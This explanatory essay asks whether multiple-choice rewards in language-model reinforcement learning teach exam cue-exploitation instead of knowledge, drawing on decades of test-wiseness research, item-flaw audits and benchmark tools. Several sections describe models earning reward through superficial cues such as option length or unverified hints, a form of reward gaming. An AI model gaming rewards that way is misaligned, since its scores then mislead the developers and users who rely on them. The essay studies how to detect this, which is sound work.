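# Do verifiable multiple-choice rewards train test-wiseness instead of knowledge?

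## What is a multiple-choice reward, and what would it mean for a model to become test-wise?

AI developers use multiple-choice exam questions to train language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a program can mark the answers. The model answers a question, the program compares its letter with the answer sheet and returns a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. That score is the multiple-choice reward, and apart from a check on format, it depends only on the letter. Test-wiseness is exam researchers' term for the skill of finding the right letter without the knowledge that the exam tests. Rewarding correct letters could in principle train the knowledge, the skill, or a mixture of both.

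### The parts of an item

Test developers call a question and its answer options an item. The US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021) describes the parts of an item in its guide for medical exam writers. The stem is the question, often with a case description before it. The options are one key, which earns the mark, and several distractors, which should attract people who lack the knowledge. A distractor can be partly true, as long as experts agree that the key is better. The guide also recommends the "cover-the-options" rule, which checks that someone who knows the subject could usually answer from the stem alone.

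With *k* options, a blind guess is correct with probability 1/*k*, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. Guessing therefore inflates raw scores. A test-taker who knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option items and guesses blindly on the other 60 will score 40 + 60/4 = 55 on average.

An invented example, the grapefruit item, has two common faults:

> How does grapefruit juice strengthen the effect of felodipine, a drug for high blood pressure?
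>
> A. It slows removal by the kidneys.
> B. In most people, it blocks an enzyme in the gut wall that would otherwise break down much of each dose.
> C. It makes the stomach empty faster.
> D. It turns into felodipine when chilled.

The key is B, which is also by far the longest option and the only one with qualifications ("in most people", "much of"). Option D is absurd, so anyone can discard it. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a study of Spanish exams from 2009 to 2013, includes both faults in a checklist it adapted from NBME guidelines. Each fault is a cue, a feature of the item that helps people who know nothing about the subject guess the key.

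### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of responses that earn higher rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward by checking the answer, so developers don't need a human judge or a second model trained to imitate one. Early work concentrated on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Exam questions extend the method to medicine and other subjects that have many old questions available.

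The program can be very short. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on about 10,000 items from US medical exams. Their program returns −1 if the response does not put its reasoning in one marked block and its answer in another. Otherwise, it returns 1 if the answer letter matches the key and 0 if it does not. *WildSci* (2026), which uses science items, gives only 1 or 0 and reshuffles the options on every pass through the data so that the model cannot simply memorize the positions of the correct answers.

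Suppose a model receives the grapefruit item during such training, with the stem and the four options as text. It generates, say, eight complete responses, called rollouts, which differ because the model draws each word partly at random. Four of them end in B, three in C and one in A. The program gives the four B rollouts a reward of 1 and the rest 0.

*WildSci* turns those rewards into changes in the model using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each rollout against the others for the same question. The average reward in this group is 0.5, so each B rollout is 0.5 above average and every other rollout is 0.5 below. This difference, which GRPO usually also rescales by the spread of the group's rewards, is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training makes a rollout more or less likely. The update then raises the probability of the text in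 the B rollouts, including the reasoning, and lowers the probability of the text in the others. If all eight rollouts had ended in B, every advantage would have been zero and the item would not have changed the model. Zhang and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, which uses advantages in the same way but estimates the expected reward with a separately trained component instead of a group average.

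The four B rollouts all get the same advantage, though they may have little in common except their last letter. In one, the model recalls the gut enzyme. In another, it works out that the juice must act before the drug reaches the bloodstream, which leaves B and C, and it picks B. In a third, it notes that B is the most detailed option. The fourth contains a line of irrelevant text followed by a B.

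Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, define a response as a chain of reasoning *c* and a selected option *a*. The reward is 1 if *a* matches the key and 0 otherwise, regardless of *c*. They call the reward spurious when a correct choice follows from flawed reasoning. The risk is much smaller with open questions, because a faulty calculation seldom produces the right number by accident, whereas faulty reasoning about four options will often lead to the right letter. Some developers have therefore avoided the format. Guo and colleagues report that the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two Chinese reasoning models, either discarded multiple-choice items or rewrote them as open questions.

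### What test-wiseness means

*The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores* (Tsuchihira, 2008) quotes the standard definition of test-wiseness, which Jason Millman, Carol Bishop and Robert Ebel published in 1965. They defined it as a person's capacity to "utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or the test-taking situation, to get a high score. They added that this capacity is logically independent of knowledge of the subject.

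Knowledge and test-wiseness are logically independent, but they can still go together in practice. Tsuchihira gave 67 Japanese students a 33-item test of test-wiseness and the listening section of a sample TOEFL, a widely used English exam, and found a correlation of 0.38 between the scores (after a transformation to make them more normally distributed). This figure is rough because the test-wiseness scale had low internal consistency, and Tsuchihira allows that better readers of English may have understood its items better. Still, one training run could improve both knowledge and test-wiseness in a language model, so evidence that a model learned some medicine would not rule out that it also became more test-wise on medical exams.

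Test-wiseness is one source of what testing researchers call construct-irrelevant variance. A construct is what a test is meant to measure, such as knowledge of pharmacology, and construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences between scores that comes from something else. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, divides it into two kinds. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a knowledge test demands so much reading that poor readers fail it. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, and his leading example is an item format with extraneous clues that let some people answer correctly. Test-wiseness on the grapefruit item is an example of this second kind.

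In Messick's other example of easiness, some test-takers are already familiar with the reading passage. The equivalent for a language model is having seen the test items in its training text, which also inflates scores but requires no skill with cues. Messick calls what counts as irrelevant a "tricky and contentious issue", since it depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Ruling out the kidneys is irrelevant if the item is meant to measure the ability to name the enzyme unaided, but relevant if it is meant to measure a general understanding of how the body handles drugs.

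### Four routes to the right letter

A test-taker can choose B through knowledge, partial knowledge (which rules out some options but does not identify the answer), cues, or blind guessing. These approaches give different results on the grapefruit item, and the results differ more when someone alters the item.

| Route | What the test-taker does | Chance of B | If the options are hidden | If C becomes the longest, most qualified option |
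|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recalls the gut enzyme | Close to 1 | Still answers correctly | Still picks B |
| Partial knowledge | Knows that the juice acts before the drug reaches the blood; drops A and D, then guesses | 1/2 | Usually fails | 1/2 |
| Cues | Picks the longest, most qualified option | 1 | Fails | Picks C |
| Blind guessing | Picks any letter | 1/4 | Fails | 1/4 |

A test-taker who uses cues only to rule out D as absurd, then guesses among the other three options, has a 1/3 chance of being right. Real responses also combine knowledge with cues. For example, a test-taker may rule out A through partial knowledge and then choose B over C because B is longer. Blind guessing earns spurious rewards but is not test-wiseness, because it uses no feature of the item.

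Cues can help people guess about as well as partial knowledge does. Royal and Hedgpeth (2013), in *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates*, gave 63 items from a medical school's exams to 14 of its office staff, none of whom had training in medicine or the sciences. After each item, the staff reported how they had answered. Their random guesses were right 24% of the time, about what chance predicts. Guesses from cues and from partial knowledge were both right 45–49% of the time, and answers the staff did not regard as guesses were right only 70% of the time. Cues worked slightly better than partial knowledge on easy items, but partial knowledge worked better on harder ones. The sample is tiny and people are imperfect judges of their own reasoning, but the similar success rates suggest that it is hard to tell from scores alone whether someone used cues or partial knowledge.

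### What would count as evidence

A rise in multiple-choice accuracy after training could come from any of the routes to a correct answer except blind guessing, because training can't raise the accuracy of blind guessing above chance. Researchers have to change the items to tell the other routes apart.

One method is the stem-only test, which removes the options and requires the model to write the answer. If training added knowledge of how grapefruit juice works, the model should do better on this test too. A gain that disappears without the options is evidence of test-wiseness, but not decisive evidence, because partial knowledge also helps only when the options are present. For example, a model that has become better at ruling out kidneys may still be unable to name the enzyme.

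Comparing items with and without cues is a more specific test. If training made a model test-wise, its gains should concentrate on items where a cue points to the key, and its accuracy should fall on items where a cue points to a distractor. For example, someone could lengthen option C of the grapefruit item to "In most people, it makes the stomach empty somewhat faster than it otherwise would after a meal" and shorten B to "It blocks a gut enzyme". A model that relies on length will switch to C, while one that answers from the pharmacology should still choose B.

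The choices-only test, which shows the options and hides the stem, is a less direct measure of test-wiseness than it appears, because a model can also use knowledge to choose an answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined the written reasoning of models that answered without seeing the question. Some of it relied on shallow cues, but more often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out inaccurate options or guessed the missing question. The options of the grapefruit item mention felodipine, a gut enzyme and something that can be chilled. A model with enough knowledge could infer the question from these details and then answer it.

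Part of a gain may also come from learning the answer format, rather than from knowledge or cues. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) covers 18 recent releases of models trained with RLVR or for reasoning. In 13 of them, the developers reported multiple-choice results outside the training subject, which they scored by extracting the answer from the model's written response. A model that learns to put its letter where the extraction program looks will score higher even if nothing else changes. This could happen early in training, since Zhang and colleagues found that their model at first gave reasoned answers but ignored the required layout. A fair comparison therefore has to credit the untrained model for correct answers that it put in the wrong place.

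### Cue use before and after training

Even clear evidence that a model uses cues doesn't show how it came to use them. A model may favour long options before any reward training, perhaps because long options are often right in the exams in its earlier training data. If we tested only the finished model, we would mistake this existing habit for an effect of the reward.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how to separate the two in *Of Chains and Gains*. They had a model of 7 billion parameters rate the quality of images from 1 to 5, which is not a multiple-choice task, and GRPO rewarded ratings close to the human average. They added a cue irrelevant to the image to each prompt, such as a neutral sentence that appeared either once or eight times. They trained one copy of the model on data where the long text accompanied high-quality images about 90% of the time. They trained a second copy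 with the cues shuffled, so that text length did not predict quality. They then tested both copies and the original model with the cue aligned with quality, shuffled, reversed and removed.

Text length barely affected the original model's ratings, which differed by 0.03 points between long and short text for the same image. The difference was 0.59 points in the copy for which length had predicted quality and 0.01 in the shuffled copy, so here the training created the cue use. A different cue, an unverified "preliminary rating" of 4.5 or 1.5, already shifted the original model's ratings by 0.82 points. Training raised this shift to 1.37 points when the hint was informative and cut it to less than 0.01 when it was not. The same algorithm with the same kind of reward thus strengthened or nearly erased the model's existing reliance on the hint, depending on whether the hint predicted the reward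 in the training data.

The reversed condition shows how much the first copy relied on text length. When text length was aligned with quality, the first copy's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human judgement, compared with 0.82 for the shuffled copy. When the cue was reversed, the first copy's correlation fell to 0.59, while the shuffled copy's stayed at about 0.82. Testing only the aligned condition would have made the first copy look like the better judge of images.

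The same design can be used with exam items. Researchers could train one copy of a model on items where the correct answer is usually the longest option, and another copy on the same items with the option lengths evened out. They would then test both copies and the original model on items where the correct answer is longest and on items where a wrong answer is longest. If the first copy scores highest on the first set and lowest on the second, the reward has taught it to use length. If all three models favour long options equally, the original model already had that habit before this training.

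## What did testing research find about people who score without the knowledge?

Education researchers studied test-wiseness for decades before anyone trained a language model on exam items. In 1951 the psychologist Robert Thorndike described it as a lasting trait that included shrewdness about when to guess and "a keen eye for secondary and extraneous cues". He thought it made test scores less valid. *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (Yang, 2000), a doctoral thesis that reviews the early literature, dates the first empirical study to 1964. Most later researchers have worked from a list of strategies published in 1965.

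### The 1965 taxonomy

Millman, Bishop and Ebel published this list with their definition of test-wiseness. It has six groups of strategies, four of which work on any test. The other two depend on the habits or purposes of the person who wrote the test, so a test-taker has to learn them from earlier tests of the same kind.

| Where it works | Strategy | Examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
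| Any test | Time use | Work fast, mark skipped items, return to them later | Avoids losing marks |
| Any test | Error avoidance | Read the directions closely, check all answers | Avoids losing marks |
| Any test | Guessing | Answer every item if wrong answers cost nothing | Gains marks |
| Any test | Deductive reasoning | Drop options known to be wrong; drop two options that imply each other; use facts given away in other items | Gains marks |
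| Tests of a familiar kind | Intent consideration | Answer as the author meant, at the level of sophistication the author expects | Avoids losing marks |
| Tests of a familiar kind | Cue use | Pick the longest or most carefully qualified option, or one that resembles the stem | Gains marks |

On the grapefruit item, choosing B for its length is cue use, and eliminating D as absurd is deductive reasoning. Deductive reasoning usually requires some knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that test-wiseness is independent of knowledge. Testing researchers still disagree about whether to count elimination as a trick.

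The last column of the table matters for interpreting scores. A pupil who runs out of time scores lower than her knowledge deserves, so teaching her to pace herself makes the score more accurate by removing what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty. A pupil who learns to pick the longest option gains marks that her knowledge did not earn, which is construct-irrelevant easiness. Later definitions of test-wiseness often covered only one of these effects. Yang quotes two from 1972. Thomas Oakland defined test-wiseness as using a test's format to get a score in line with one's abilities, while James Diamond and William Evans defined it as getting credit without knowing the subject. Nguyen (2003), in *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*, found the definitions as inconsistent as the many names for the concept. Some authors treated it as a product of faulty tests,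 others as a trait of the person, and others as a combination.

Some of the strategies have close counterparts in reward training. Learning the required answer format is a form of error avoidance. The taxonomy's strategy of answering every item also applies, because the model gets no penalty for a wrong letter.

### Measuring test-wiseness

An ordinary exam can't measure test-wiseness, because a right answer might come from knowledge. Researchers therefore wrote items whose answers their test-takers were very unlikely to know, and planted a cue in each. An invented example:

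> The Brannick Ferry Act of 1641 mainly regulated
>
> A. the sale of wool.
> B. the fares that ferry owners charged.
> C. the election of judges.
> D. the height of town walls.

The act in the question is made up, so nobody can recall what it regulated. Someone who notices that option B repeats a word from the stem will choose it, while someone who notices nothing has a 25% chance of picking it by guessing. Over many such items, a score above chance shows that the person uses the cues.

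Gibb built the first full test of this kind for the 1964 study. It had 70 history items, ten for each of seven cues. In some items, the correct answer resembled a word in the stem, was longer than the distractors, was more precise, or was the only option that fitted the stem's grammar. In others, the distractors were absurd or contained words such as "always" and "never", or another item gave the answer away. In 1966, Millman used "content-free" items spread across literature, mathematics, history, political science and biology, and found that the subject made little difference to scores, which is some evidence that the tests measured a skill that carries over between subjects.

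Harvill (1985), in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, adapted the method to medicine. Harvill wrote two parallel forms of 24 items each, with four items for each of six cues:

- two options that mean the same thing, so that neither can be the key
- an umbrella term that covers the other options
- an answer given away in another item
- options that converge on the key, because the key shares something with each of the others
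- a key that is longer than the distractors
- a key that resembles the stem

Thirty-nine students entering medical school averaged 64.1% on one form and 65.7% on the other. Blind guessing would give 20–25% on items with four or five options. The students therefore already had a good deal of test-taking skill, though the items had medical content and some students may have known a few answers. Their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points on each form. Harvill had doubts about the items on convergence.

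Most of these tests rank people imprecisely. Researchers measure precision by internal consistency, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when people who do well on some items also do well on the rest. Harvill's forms each reached 0.65 alone and 0.79 combined. Gibb's test reached 0.72 with untrained students. Yang's review gives much lower figures for other tests, including a median of 0.44 for one that Malcolm Slakter and colleagues gave to 1,070 pupils in 1970, and 0.37 for a 24-item test that Todd Rogers and David Bateson gave to 936 Canadian students in their last year of school.

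Rogers and Bateson's interviews help explain the low figures. The 36 highest and 41 lowest scorers thought aloud while answering similar items. The high scorers used the strategies far more, so the test did measure a real difference. But most students who didn't know an answer ruled out one or two options and then guessed at random among the rest. Someone who can reduce four options to two will be right half the time, and a short test has too few items to average out the luck in those guesses.

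Low consistency also limits how strongly a scale can correlate with other measures. At a consistency of 0.37, the correlation should not exceed about 0.61 (the square root of 0.37), even if both measure exactly the same skill. Weak correlations between test-wiseness and other scores are therefore poor evidence that the two are unrelated.

### Growth, stability and links with ability

Crehan, Slakter and Koehler (1974), in *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness*, tested 539 American pupils in grades 5 to 11 (roughly ages 10 to 17) and again two years later. Their items covered four cues: resemblance between an option and the stem, absurd options, similar options, and words such as "always". Scores rose significantly in four of five comparisons. Crehan and colleagues also concluded that test-wiseness was a stable characteristic across these grades. Both findings can be true if most pupils improve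 but keep roughly the same rank.

Experience with tests is one likely cause of the rise, but pupils also read and reason better after two more years of school, and both skills help with items like these. The study followed pupils as they grew up and did not assign some of them to take more tests, so it can't show how much of the rise came from experience with tests.

The same difficulty affects the link between test-wiseness and ability. Millikin (1975), in *Some correlates of test-wiseness among high school students*, tested 306 eleventh graders and found that the more test-wise had better grades and scored higher on a test of general mental ability and on standardized achievement tests. The link with achievement scores was the strongest. Judging from the test statistics, test-wiseness accounted for roughly an eighth of the variation in those scores. It may have raised the scores directly,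 since achievement tests of the time relied heavily on multiple choice, or quick learners may pick up both the school subjects and the test-taking tricks. Millikin also found that average test-wiseness differed among Mexican-American, Black and White students, but found no difference between boys and girls. If some groups have had less chance to learn the strategies, a score gap between groups will partly reflect that.

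### How much of a real exam is open to it?

Studies with planted cues show that people can use them, but a professionally written exam may contain few. Yang's own study looked at the TOEFL, the English exam that many universities require of foreign applicants. He gave 390 Chinese candidates a test of test-wiseness and a full practice TOEFL published by the exam's maker. About 70% or more of them could spot and use absurd options, similar options and pairs of opposites.

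Two judges then looked for TOEFL items that a test-wise person could exploit, and Yang kept only those that the candidates' answers also suggested were exploitable. These made up 48–64% of the items in the listening and reading sections. Candidates scored significantly higher on them than on the other items. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the candidates' answers had helped to select the items, and some of the items may just have been easy.

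Yang asked 23 test-wise and 17 test-naive candidates to think aloud while they answered selected TOEFL items. The test-wise group got more items right, especially the susceptible ones, and they looked for cues more persistently and combined them more logically. They also knew more English. Yang attributed their advantage on susceptible items to combining test-wiseness with partial knowledge, so the 48–64% is an estimate of how many items test-wiseness can help with, not of how many a person who knows no English could answer.

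### Reading questions without the passage

Reading exams allow a more direct check because researchers can remove the passage. If a question tests comprehension of the passage, people who have not read it should do no better than chance.

In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave 197 college students reading questions from the SAT, the main US college entrance exam, without the passages. Across two experiments, the students scored well above chance. Those with higher SAT verbal scores did better, and questions that were hard in normal use tended to be hard without the passages too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading section substantially measures things other than reading comprehension.

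Another exam produced similar results. In *Passageless Comprehension on the Nelson-Denny Reading Test* (2010), Coleman, Lindstrom and colleagues gave 253 US college students the five-option questions from an adult reading test without the passages. The students got 44–47% right, compared with 20% for blind guessing. A student who guessed blindly on every question they couldn't answer would need to know about 31% of the answers to score 45%.

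Before the College Board revised the SAT in 1994, Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested questions like those planned for the new version. They gave the questions without the passages to able students at eight secondary schools and asked how they had chosen their answers. According to Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, a news report on the study, the researchers compared the results of these 350 students with those of 10,000 others who had taken the new test with its passages. The 350 students scored above chance but below the others, by up to 21 percentage points on some items. Because the 350 were unusually able, that gap probably understates how much the passages help.

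The students most often chose answers that were consistent with the other questions, or worked out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and options. Powers and Wilson found that these two strategies also succeeded more often than the others, which had less to do with reading. For example, if one question asks why the author admires a certain painter and another asks which of the painter's critics the author rejects, a student can infer that the passage defends the painter and rule out any option in which the author attacks the painter's work.

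*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reported that students still scored far above chance without the passages on two forms of the revised exam. These scores correlated strongly with the students' SAT verbal scores, and more than 60% of the questions were classed as flawed in the item analysis.

### Does this make the exam invalid?

Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin, researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT, defended the test on two grounds. In their first reply, *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994), they used 65 features of reading items to predict how hard the items were. Of these, 46 described the passage and 19 described the question. Passage features accounted for a substantial part of the differences in difficulty, sometimes more than half, while question features accounted for little. They argued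 that Katz's group had exaggerated the role of factors other than the passage. The group answered in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, restating its finding that performance with and without the passages is highly correlated.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Difficult passages can make questions harder for people who read them, even if people who skip the passages can still answer many of the questions correctly more often than chance. The regression therefore supports the claim that reading affects scores when people take the test normally, but it doesn't contradict the results from people who answered without the passages.

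Freedle and Kostin's second argument, in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), addressed those results more directly. They found that people without the passage guess better when they see more of its questions together, because they can pool information across the set. They called this an artificial improvement, produced by taking the passage away. They also found that scores with and without the passage become more alike as the number of questions grows. They attributed this to people looking for a coherent theme in both cases, which they considered part of reading comprehension. On this view, a valid test should show a correlation between the two conditions.

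The disagreement is about what people do when they have the passage. Testing people without it shows that they can reach the answer another way, but not how often they do so when they have the text. Half of Powers and Wilson's students thought that skipping the passage might help only if time was short. *Kognitive Verarbeitung von Leseverständnisitems mit und ohne Text* (Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards, 2014) gives some support to both sides. In this study of 366 students, people could solve German reading items without the text, but scores with the text also reflected how efficiently they read. The processes behind the answers looked very similar with and without the text, and the items measured those processes less reliably as more of the text was removed.

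Even so, questions that can be answered without their passage can cause practical harm. In *Comprehending the Gray Oral Reading Test Without Reading It*, Keenan and Betjemann (2006) studied a test that psychologists use to diagnose reading problems in children. People who hadn't read the passages still scored above chance on 86% of the questions. Children with a reading disorder did as well as other children on those questions and worse only on the ones that required the passage, so the test could miss their disorder.

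### Coaching

Coaching is the closest human parallel to training a model on exam rewards, because its purpose is to raise scores. Three of the test-wiseness studies included training, and their designs make it fairly clear what the students learned.

Gibb compared 101 college students trained in cues with 92 untrained students. The trained group scored significantly higher on the 70 history items, and since training in cues teaches no history, the difference must be mostly test-taking skill. Internal consistency was also higher in the trained group (0.90 compared with 0.72), plausibly because trained students applied the cues across the whole test while untrained students noticed them only occasionally. Harvill likewise found that nursing and medical students improved on the health-science test after lessons in test-taking.

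Both of those studies used tests full of planted cues, but Jeffrey Smith's 1982 work, which Yang describes, used questions from a real exam. Smith taught high school students the convergence strategy, which relies on the fact that question writers create distractors by varying the key. In one example, the options are "before breakfast", "on a full stomach", "with meals" and "before going to bed". Two of these concern a time of day and three concern food. Only "before breakfast" concerns both, so it is the best guess, even without the question. Adults who saw only the options of such items picked the key more often than chance. The students who learned the strategy outscored a comparison group on an SAT verbal section. The comparison group had been taught other test-taking skills, so extra attention or confidence probably doesn't explain the difference.

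Ordinary coaching programmes combine this kind of advice with practice, and sometimes teach the subject too. *Effects of Coaching Programs on Achievement Test Performance* (Bangert-Drowns, Kulik and Kulik, 1983) combined 30 controlled studies and found an average gain of 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the ranking to about the 60th percentile. *Effects of Training in Test-Taking Skills on Achievement Test Performance* (Samson, 1985) combined 24 studies of school pupils and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move the same student to about the 63rd percentile.

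Gains from coaching are smaller on the SAT. *Effectiveness of Coaching for Aptitude Tests* (Kulik, Bangert-Drowns and Kulik, 1984) found an average gain of 0.15 standard deviations across 14 studies. *Preparation for College Admission Exams* (Briggs, 2009) reviewed later research and estimated that coaching adds about 10–20 points in mathematics and 5–10 in reading, on sections scored from 200 to 800. Raw before-and-after gains are larger, but students also improve when they simply retake the exam, and those who pay for coaching differ from those who don't. The better studies try to account for both.

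Whether these gains reflect knowledge depends on what the programme taught. Samson's programmes taught test-taking, so most of the 0.33 probably didn't come from new subject knowledge. But some of it may have come from pupils who stopped misreading directions or running out of time, which made their scores more accurate. Gains from SAT coaching are harder to interpret. Courses often review algebra and geometry, so the larger gain in mathematics may mean that students learned some of it. The mathematics section may also be more open to tactics, such as trying each option in the equation. An average score on the same multiple-choice exam can't distinguish the two explanations.

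The size of these effects is a poor guide to what reward training could do. Coaching usually lasts hours or weeks, and a coach explains the tactics in words. A model in RLVR gets no explanation, but it may answer thousands of items several times each, with a reward after every attempt. The human studies show that people can learn to use cues and that this skill can raise scores on a real exam, but they don't test whether people would discover the cues just from having their answers marked.

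## Which features of an item give the answer away, and how common are they in AI benchmarks?

A model can learn a cue from rewards only if the cue predicts the correct answer in its training items. Choosing the longest option raises the score on an exam whose author wrote long correct answers, but lowers it if the author disguised them. An audit of the items can show that a cue exists, but showing that test-takers or models use it requires an experiment.

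### Eight cues

The first five cues in the table come from a checklist in *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for medical teachers. The examples are invented.

| Cue | Example | Why it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or more qualified key | Option B of the grapefruit item | The author adds detail so that nobody can dispute the key |
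| Absolute words in distractors | "Antibiotics always cure pneumonia", beside the key "Antibiotics can cure bacterial pneumonia" | Overstating a true claim is an easy way to make it false |
| Grammatical mismatch | "A bird that cannot fly is an": ostrich, falcon, heron, swan | The author fits the key to the stem and adds the distractors later |
| Word shared by stem and key | "What does a barometer measure?" Key: "barometric pressure" | The author takes both from the same passage of a textbook |
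| Convergence | 5 mg daily (key), 5 mg weekly, 50 mg daily, 5 g daily | The author makes distractors by changing one part of the key at a time |
| Odd one out | "Nothing happens" (key), "You drown", "You fall in and drown", "You die in the water" | The author runs out of distinct mistakes and rewords one |
| Absurd distractor | Option D of the grapefruit item | The format demands four or five options and the author can think of only three |
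| Key position | Key at B or C | Authors tend to hide the key in the middle |

Another flaw on the checklist is when some of the options together cover every possibility. If three options are high, normal and low potassium, one of them must be right, so a test-taker can rule out the fourth option without knowing any medicine.

Convergence means choosing the option that shares most with the others, while the odd one out is the option that shares least. Convergence works when the item writer built the distractors from the correct answer, and choosing the odd one out works when the distractors were built from one another. A person can often see which kind of item it is, but a model in reward training would have to learn this from which choices earned rewards.

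### Flaws in real exams

Rush, Rankin and White (2016) examined a year of exams that 50 lecturers had written for veterinary students in Kansas, in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*. Among 1,682 multiple-choice items, they found implausible distractors in 22.9%, a correct answer that was the longest option in 20.6%, grammatical clues in 15.4% and absolute terms in 5.9%. *Nonfunctional distractor analysis* covered another 181 exam items and classed 205 of their 649 distractors (31.6%) as nonfunctional, which normally means that hardly any students chose them. Some of those distractors were probably absurd, but students also ignore a sensible distractor when they know the subject well.

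Other flaws, such as vague wording, double negatives and irrelevant detail in the stem, make items harder and can lead a well-prepared student to the wrong option. In *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, Downing (2005) found that 36–65% of the items on four medical school exams broke at least one writing rule. The flawed items were up to 15 percentage points harder than sound items on the same material. Pass rates on the flawed items alone were typically 3.5 points lower, and on one exam 35 points lower.

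Tarrant and Ware (2008), in *Impact of Item-Writing Flaws in Multiple-Choice Questions on Student Achievement*, found a more mixed effect in ten nursing exams in Hong Kong. On the full exams, 94.3% of students passed, but only 90.6% would have passed on the items without writing flaws. However, fewer students scored at least 80% on the full exams (14.5%) than on the unflawed items (20.9%). One explanation is that cues helped weak students guess, while confusing wording led strong students to miss questions they could otherwise have answered.

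### Option length

In the study by Rush and colleagues, raters flagged the key as the longest option in 20.6% of items. Most items had four or five options, so the key would be longest in about 23% of them if length were unrelated to correctness. If the raters flagged every item with a longest key, a student would have gained nothing in this bank by choosing long options. Choosing them would have helped only if the raters flagged just the conspicuous cases and conspicuously long distractors were rarer than conspicuously long keys.

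*Differential Length and Overlap with the Stem in Multiple-Choice Item Options* (Casu and García-García, 2019) cites a 1986 review of college teachers' tests from four countries, 86% of which had at least one item with a longer key. This older figure has the same weakness, because almost any test of reasonable length would have one such item by chance.

Studies disagree on whether a long correct answer makes an item easier. According to Casu and García-García, a 1997 meta-analysis found that it does, while a 2009 study found no difference. Both compared different items, which may also have differed in content. Casu and García-García instead gave 55 psychology students two versions of the same items, one with at least five extra uninformative words in the correct answer. Six of the nine items became easier with the extra words, three of them significantly. The same experiment tested the effect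 of words shared by the stem and the correct answer, and seven of nine items became easier, but only one significantly. The sample is too small to say how large either effect is.

How well a cue works also depends on who wrote the items. A statistics lecturer at East Carolina University reports that a colleague found that choosing the longest answer works well on the items publishers supply with introductory psychology textbooks. When the lecturer tried this rule on his own four-option exam, it was right on only 5% of the items, so anyone who had learned it from the publishers' items would have done much worse than someone guessing blindly. He suspected that he had overcorrected for the cue by making his distractors longer.

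### Key position

*Guess where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) reports that people who write a single question put the correct answer in a middle position up to three or four times as often as at either end. People who answer a single question look for it there at similar rates. If exams used questions as first written, a test-taker who knew nothing could therefore gain a lot by choosing B or C.

Test makers usually even out the positions of correct answers before they give the exam, which removes almost all of the bias from the final answer key. The Kansas exams had nearly equal numbers of correct answers in every position. More of the bias remains among test-takers, who favor the middle positions. On a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers fall in the two middle positions, compared with 50% if they were spread evenly. Questions with a correct answer in the middle are therefore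 slightly easier, because people who guess are more likely to pick it.

Balancing the positions of correct answers creates another, weaker cue. Bar-Hillel and Attali report in *Seek whence* that the makers of the SAT made each letter correct about equally often within each part of the test. A student who is sure of most answers in a part can then guess the letters that have come up least for the rest. Bar-Hillel and Attali estimate that such tactics could raise an SAT score by as much as 16 points. Randomly shuffling the options, as in *WildSci*, avoids this problem and is easy to do in model training.

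### Auditing AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and many consist of multiple-choice items. Some reuse school and university exams. For others, developers paid online workers to write the items or generated them with a program. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) urged benchmark makers to adopt the rules that educators use for writing items.

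*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this advice into a tool that applies 19 rules from a study of nursing exams. For each rule, a language model receives the definition, six worked examples and an item, and decides whether the item breaks the rule. Seven rules concern cues: grammar, implausible distractors, repeated words, logical giveaways, convergence, unequal length and absolute terms. Most of the others concern clarity and format, such as whether the stem asks one focused question.

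BenchMarker has a separate check for shortcuts. It shows three strong models only the options and has them choose an answer and guess the question. It flags the item if the models choose the key but their guess doesn't match the real question. The reasoning is that a model that reconstructs the question has more or less answered the item properly, while one that finds the key without doing so has probably used a superficial cue. However, that model might instead have used partial knowledge, for instance by ruling out an option that states something false.

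The team compared several models' judgements with those of human annotators. Cohen's kappa, one measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Judgement | Best model tested | Agrees with people | Agreement from calling every item sound | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing rules, AI benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
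| Writing rules, student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

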